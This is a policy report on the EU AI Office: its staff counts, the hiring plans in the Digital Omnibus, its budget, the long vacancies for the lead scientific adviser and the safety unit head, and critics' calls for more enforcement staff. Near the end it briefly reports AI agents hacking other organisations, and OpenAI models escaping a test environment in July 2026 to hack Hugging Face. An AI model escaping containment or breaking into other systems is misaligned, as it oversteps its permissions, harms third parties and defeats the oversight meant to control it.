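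In May 2024, before the Office had started work, the Commission raised its planned staff to more than 140, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the Act, gave a count that December in a Euractiv opinion article, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* and Transformer's article on hiring gave the next counts. Henna Virkkunen gave the latest in her answer to a parliamentary question, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*.

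| Date | Staff in the whole Office | Plan at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Not yet set up | 100 | DG CONNECT |
| May 2024 | Not yet at work | More than 140 | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | About 85 | More than 140 | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of 2025 | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Not given | Pisonero Hernández |

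The Office grew by about three people a month between December 2024 and June 2026. It seems to have missed the plan reported in autumn 2025, which would have brought it to roughly 160 people by December 2025. Six months after that date, Virkkunen said it had "more than 140", and she would probably have given a higher figure if it had reached 160.

Voss counted around 30 people working specifically on the AI Act in December 2024. By summer 2026 the compliance and safety units together had 71 staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the two counts cover roughly the same work, enforcement staff more than doubled in 20 months, while the whole Office grew by about two thirds.

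Virkkunen put the staff of the AI Safety unit alone at "over 40" in June 2026. Stan reported 36 in late July, and the New York Times put the unit at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Recruitment cannot explain the gap between 36 and "over 40", because the higher figure came first. The most likely explanation is that the sources counted differently, for instance over whether to include seconded national experts or people who have left but not been replaced. The figure of 36 may also have been out of date by July. About 40 is a reasonable figure to use.

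Some accounts, such as the Czech web article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), mistakenly treat 36 as the number of officials enforcing the Act across the EU. That figure leaves out the compliance unit and the national authorities, which supervise most AI systems.

### The 53, 38 and 40 extra posts

Three reports of extra staff since late 2025 add up to 131 new people, but the true number is probably closer to 40.

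*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Office planned to hire another 53 people. Two weeks later, the Commission published its Digital Omnibus proposal with a financial statement, which is available from the Council of the European Union. According to the statement, the new tasks needed 53 full-time staff, but 15 of them would come from the Office's existing staff and only 38 would be new.

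The 38 are therefore included in the 53. They are almost certainly the "additional 38 people" in McNeil's Associated Press report of 31 July 2026.

The link between the 38 posts and the 40 or so contract-agent posts expected in 2027 is less certain. The numbers are close, the 38 were also to be external staff (mostly contract agents), and funding for both in 2027 depends on that year's budget. But the financial statement included six months of salaries for 2026, and McNeil described the expansion as already happening, so some of the 38 may have started before the 2027 posts open. The Commission has not explained how the two figures relate, so it would be unsafe to add them.

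The Commission asked for the 38 posts because the Omnibus gave the Office new products to supervise, namely AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office also has to set up an EU "sandbox", a supervised environment for testing new systems, by 2028. The Commission described existing staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", meaning it thought it had enough people for its original duties, including the supervision of frontier models. The critics dispute this. The 2027 posts are in both enforcement units, so some of the new staff may still evaluate models.

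### The budget

The Digital Europe Programme funds the Office, along with supercomputing and cybersecurity projects. When member states asked about the funding in early 2024, the Commission said it was not counting on extra money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. Using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with an initial £100 million for UK AISI.

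The €11.9 million cost of the Omnibus staffing plan over 2026 and 2027 would likewise come entirely from elsewhere in the existing budget. Most of the 2027 money would come from the programme's budget line for AI, so hiring enforcement staff would leave less for AI projects.

The Council of the European Union's document budgets €4.86 million in 2027 for 48 external staff, or about €101,000 each. At that rate, 120 more people in the AI Safety unit would cost around €12 million a year, before computing and other expenses. That is a lot for an office funded with €46.5 million, but not for the EU, so the shortage seems to result more from priorities and slow procedures than from the cost of specialists.

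### The senior posts

The first vacancy to worry the Parliament was the director's post. *Commission to look for head of AI Office only when law is fully approved* (Kroet, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the Commission planned to start looking for a director only once the Act had final approval. The Commission was already recruiting technical and policy staff.

On 11 April three MEPs from different political groups, Kim van Sparrentak, Svenja Hahn and Voss, submitted a priority question to the Commission, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director of the European AI Office* (2024). They asked how the Commission would choose the director and attract candidates with international expertise, and whether those candidates would appear at public hearings in the Parliament. They wanted someone who understood both the technology and its governance, could stand up to lobbying and could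 keep talented staff. They did not ask about the number of staff.

That spring, Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development*, which appears to summarise a Euractiv report, described a limited budget, slow hiring and an overloaded staff with 64 deliverables to produce. Officials insisted preparations were on track. Lucilla Sioli, who already ran the Commission's AI directorate, became the office's director.

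The lead scientific adviser took far longer to find. The Commission first looked only inside the EU institutions, as MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. A little over 100 days after the Office was set up, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argued against this in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They thought the institutions were very unlikely to have a highly qualified AI scientist on staff. They were more worried about recruitment, because the adviser would influence whom the Office hired, and the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a respected one in charge. They pointed to the American institute, which had made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety within months.

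They were right about the internal search, which found no one suitable. The Commission then opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up to external candidates*. Applications closed on 13 December 2024. The post was graded AD 13 and paid a basic salary of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). That is nearly three times what a typical new technology specialist gets. Candidates needed EU citizenship and at least 15 years of professional experience.

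Dozens of people applied, but in May 2025 a senior official told Kroet that recruitment was still going on. The citizenship condition may have made recruitment harder. EU rules let the institutions employ non-EU citizens in some circumstances, and in 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition cases. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. After that, the Commission had good reason to avoid a non-European adviser for a law that applies mainly to American companies.

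The AI Safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, when the post went to Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported on 19 December that the post had been vacant since the Office was set up in June 2024. The adviser's post was still empty, and a recent departure made more leadership changes likely.

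The European Commission confirmed Alessandro Abate's appointment as lead scientific adviser on 3 August 2026, the day after enforcement began and almost 20 months after applications closed. Abate is a professor of verification and control who studies how to check and steer systems whose behaviour is partly random, including autonomous ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for an external scientist, and Abate is one, although he comes from a university and not a frontier AI company.

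The damage done by the vacancies is hard to judge. The code of practice for general-purpose models missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 while both posts were empty, but an official told Kroet that the Commission had extended the consultations because participants asked for more time. Even without a head or a scientific adviser, the safety unit recruited well-regarded researchers, so the fear that nobody good would come was exaggerated. Still, the unit spent its first 18 months choosing staff and methods without either of the people meant to direct that work, and by the time the adviser arrived, the Office could already order evaluations.

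### What the critics want and how the Commission replies

Voss made the most specific demand, calling in the December 2024 article for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He described the Office as "massively understaffed" and wrote that the UK institute had over 150 staff and no law to implement. Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's parliamentary office and is a prominent commentator on the Act, did not sign the article.

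The two units had 71 people in summer 2026, about a third of the 200 Voss wanted. He took that number from Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than from an estimate of the work. He asked for "the same ambition" on AI.

By autumn 2026 Voss's complaint had shifted to enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked into other organisations, Voss said on a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. He belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition politics.

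The policy organisation Pour Demain has called for 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report that Lawfare cited in May 2026. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts then asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders. If the comparison is with the AI Safety unit, the target means quadrupling its staff, or adding about 30 people a year after departures. The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 would be enough for one such year only if most of them went to that unit, but they also have to cover lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The first technology specialists will also start reaching their six-year limit in 2030, so the Office will have to replace staff in the same year that the target falls due.

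The Commission's fullest public reply is Virkkunen's answer of June 2026. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Besides giving the staff totals, Virkkunen said that most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She also pointed to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the Office's coming power to demand information and access to models.

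That answers Müller's first question better than his second. A majority of just over 40 people could be as few as 21, and a cybersecurity specialist may not be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This may help candidates with expertise in one of the other risk areas.

The Commission can also draw on people it doesn't employ. In June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel is larger than the safety unit, and the Office can appoint panel members or outside contractors to carry out evaluations. The best reply to the criticism about numbers is that a small unit can bring in experts on a specific risk when a case requires them. However, the Office needs enough specialists of its own to decide what to test,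 supervise the contractors and defend the results. Lawfare warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the checks for ties to AI companies will rule some of them out.

### Whether headcount measures the ability to enforce

Staff numbers matter more for some tasks than for others. The Office sent its first information requests within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so. Reading the answers takes more people than sending the requests, and testing several frontier models at once would take even more.

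A regulator can start work before it is fully staffed, as the Commission did with the Digital Services Act. The law's main duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. In early 2024 it was still recruiting for a team of just over 100 to enforce that law and the Digital Markets Act, according to Kroet. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Lawfare argues that they changed how platforms behaved. It also notes that this team was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from years of competition cases. The AI Office has no comparable record of examining models under legal powers, and hiring more people will not quickly provide one.

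Even with 200 staff, the office could choose dialogue with providers over using its enforcement powers. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new tools "with confidence", while a Commission official spoke of a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

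The law also limits what the Office can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The New York Times analysis that Uuk summarises lists this problem alongside the shortage of staff and money. More specialists would help the Office understand such an incident, but hiring them would not extend the Act to cover it.
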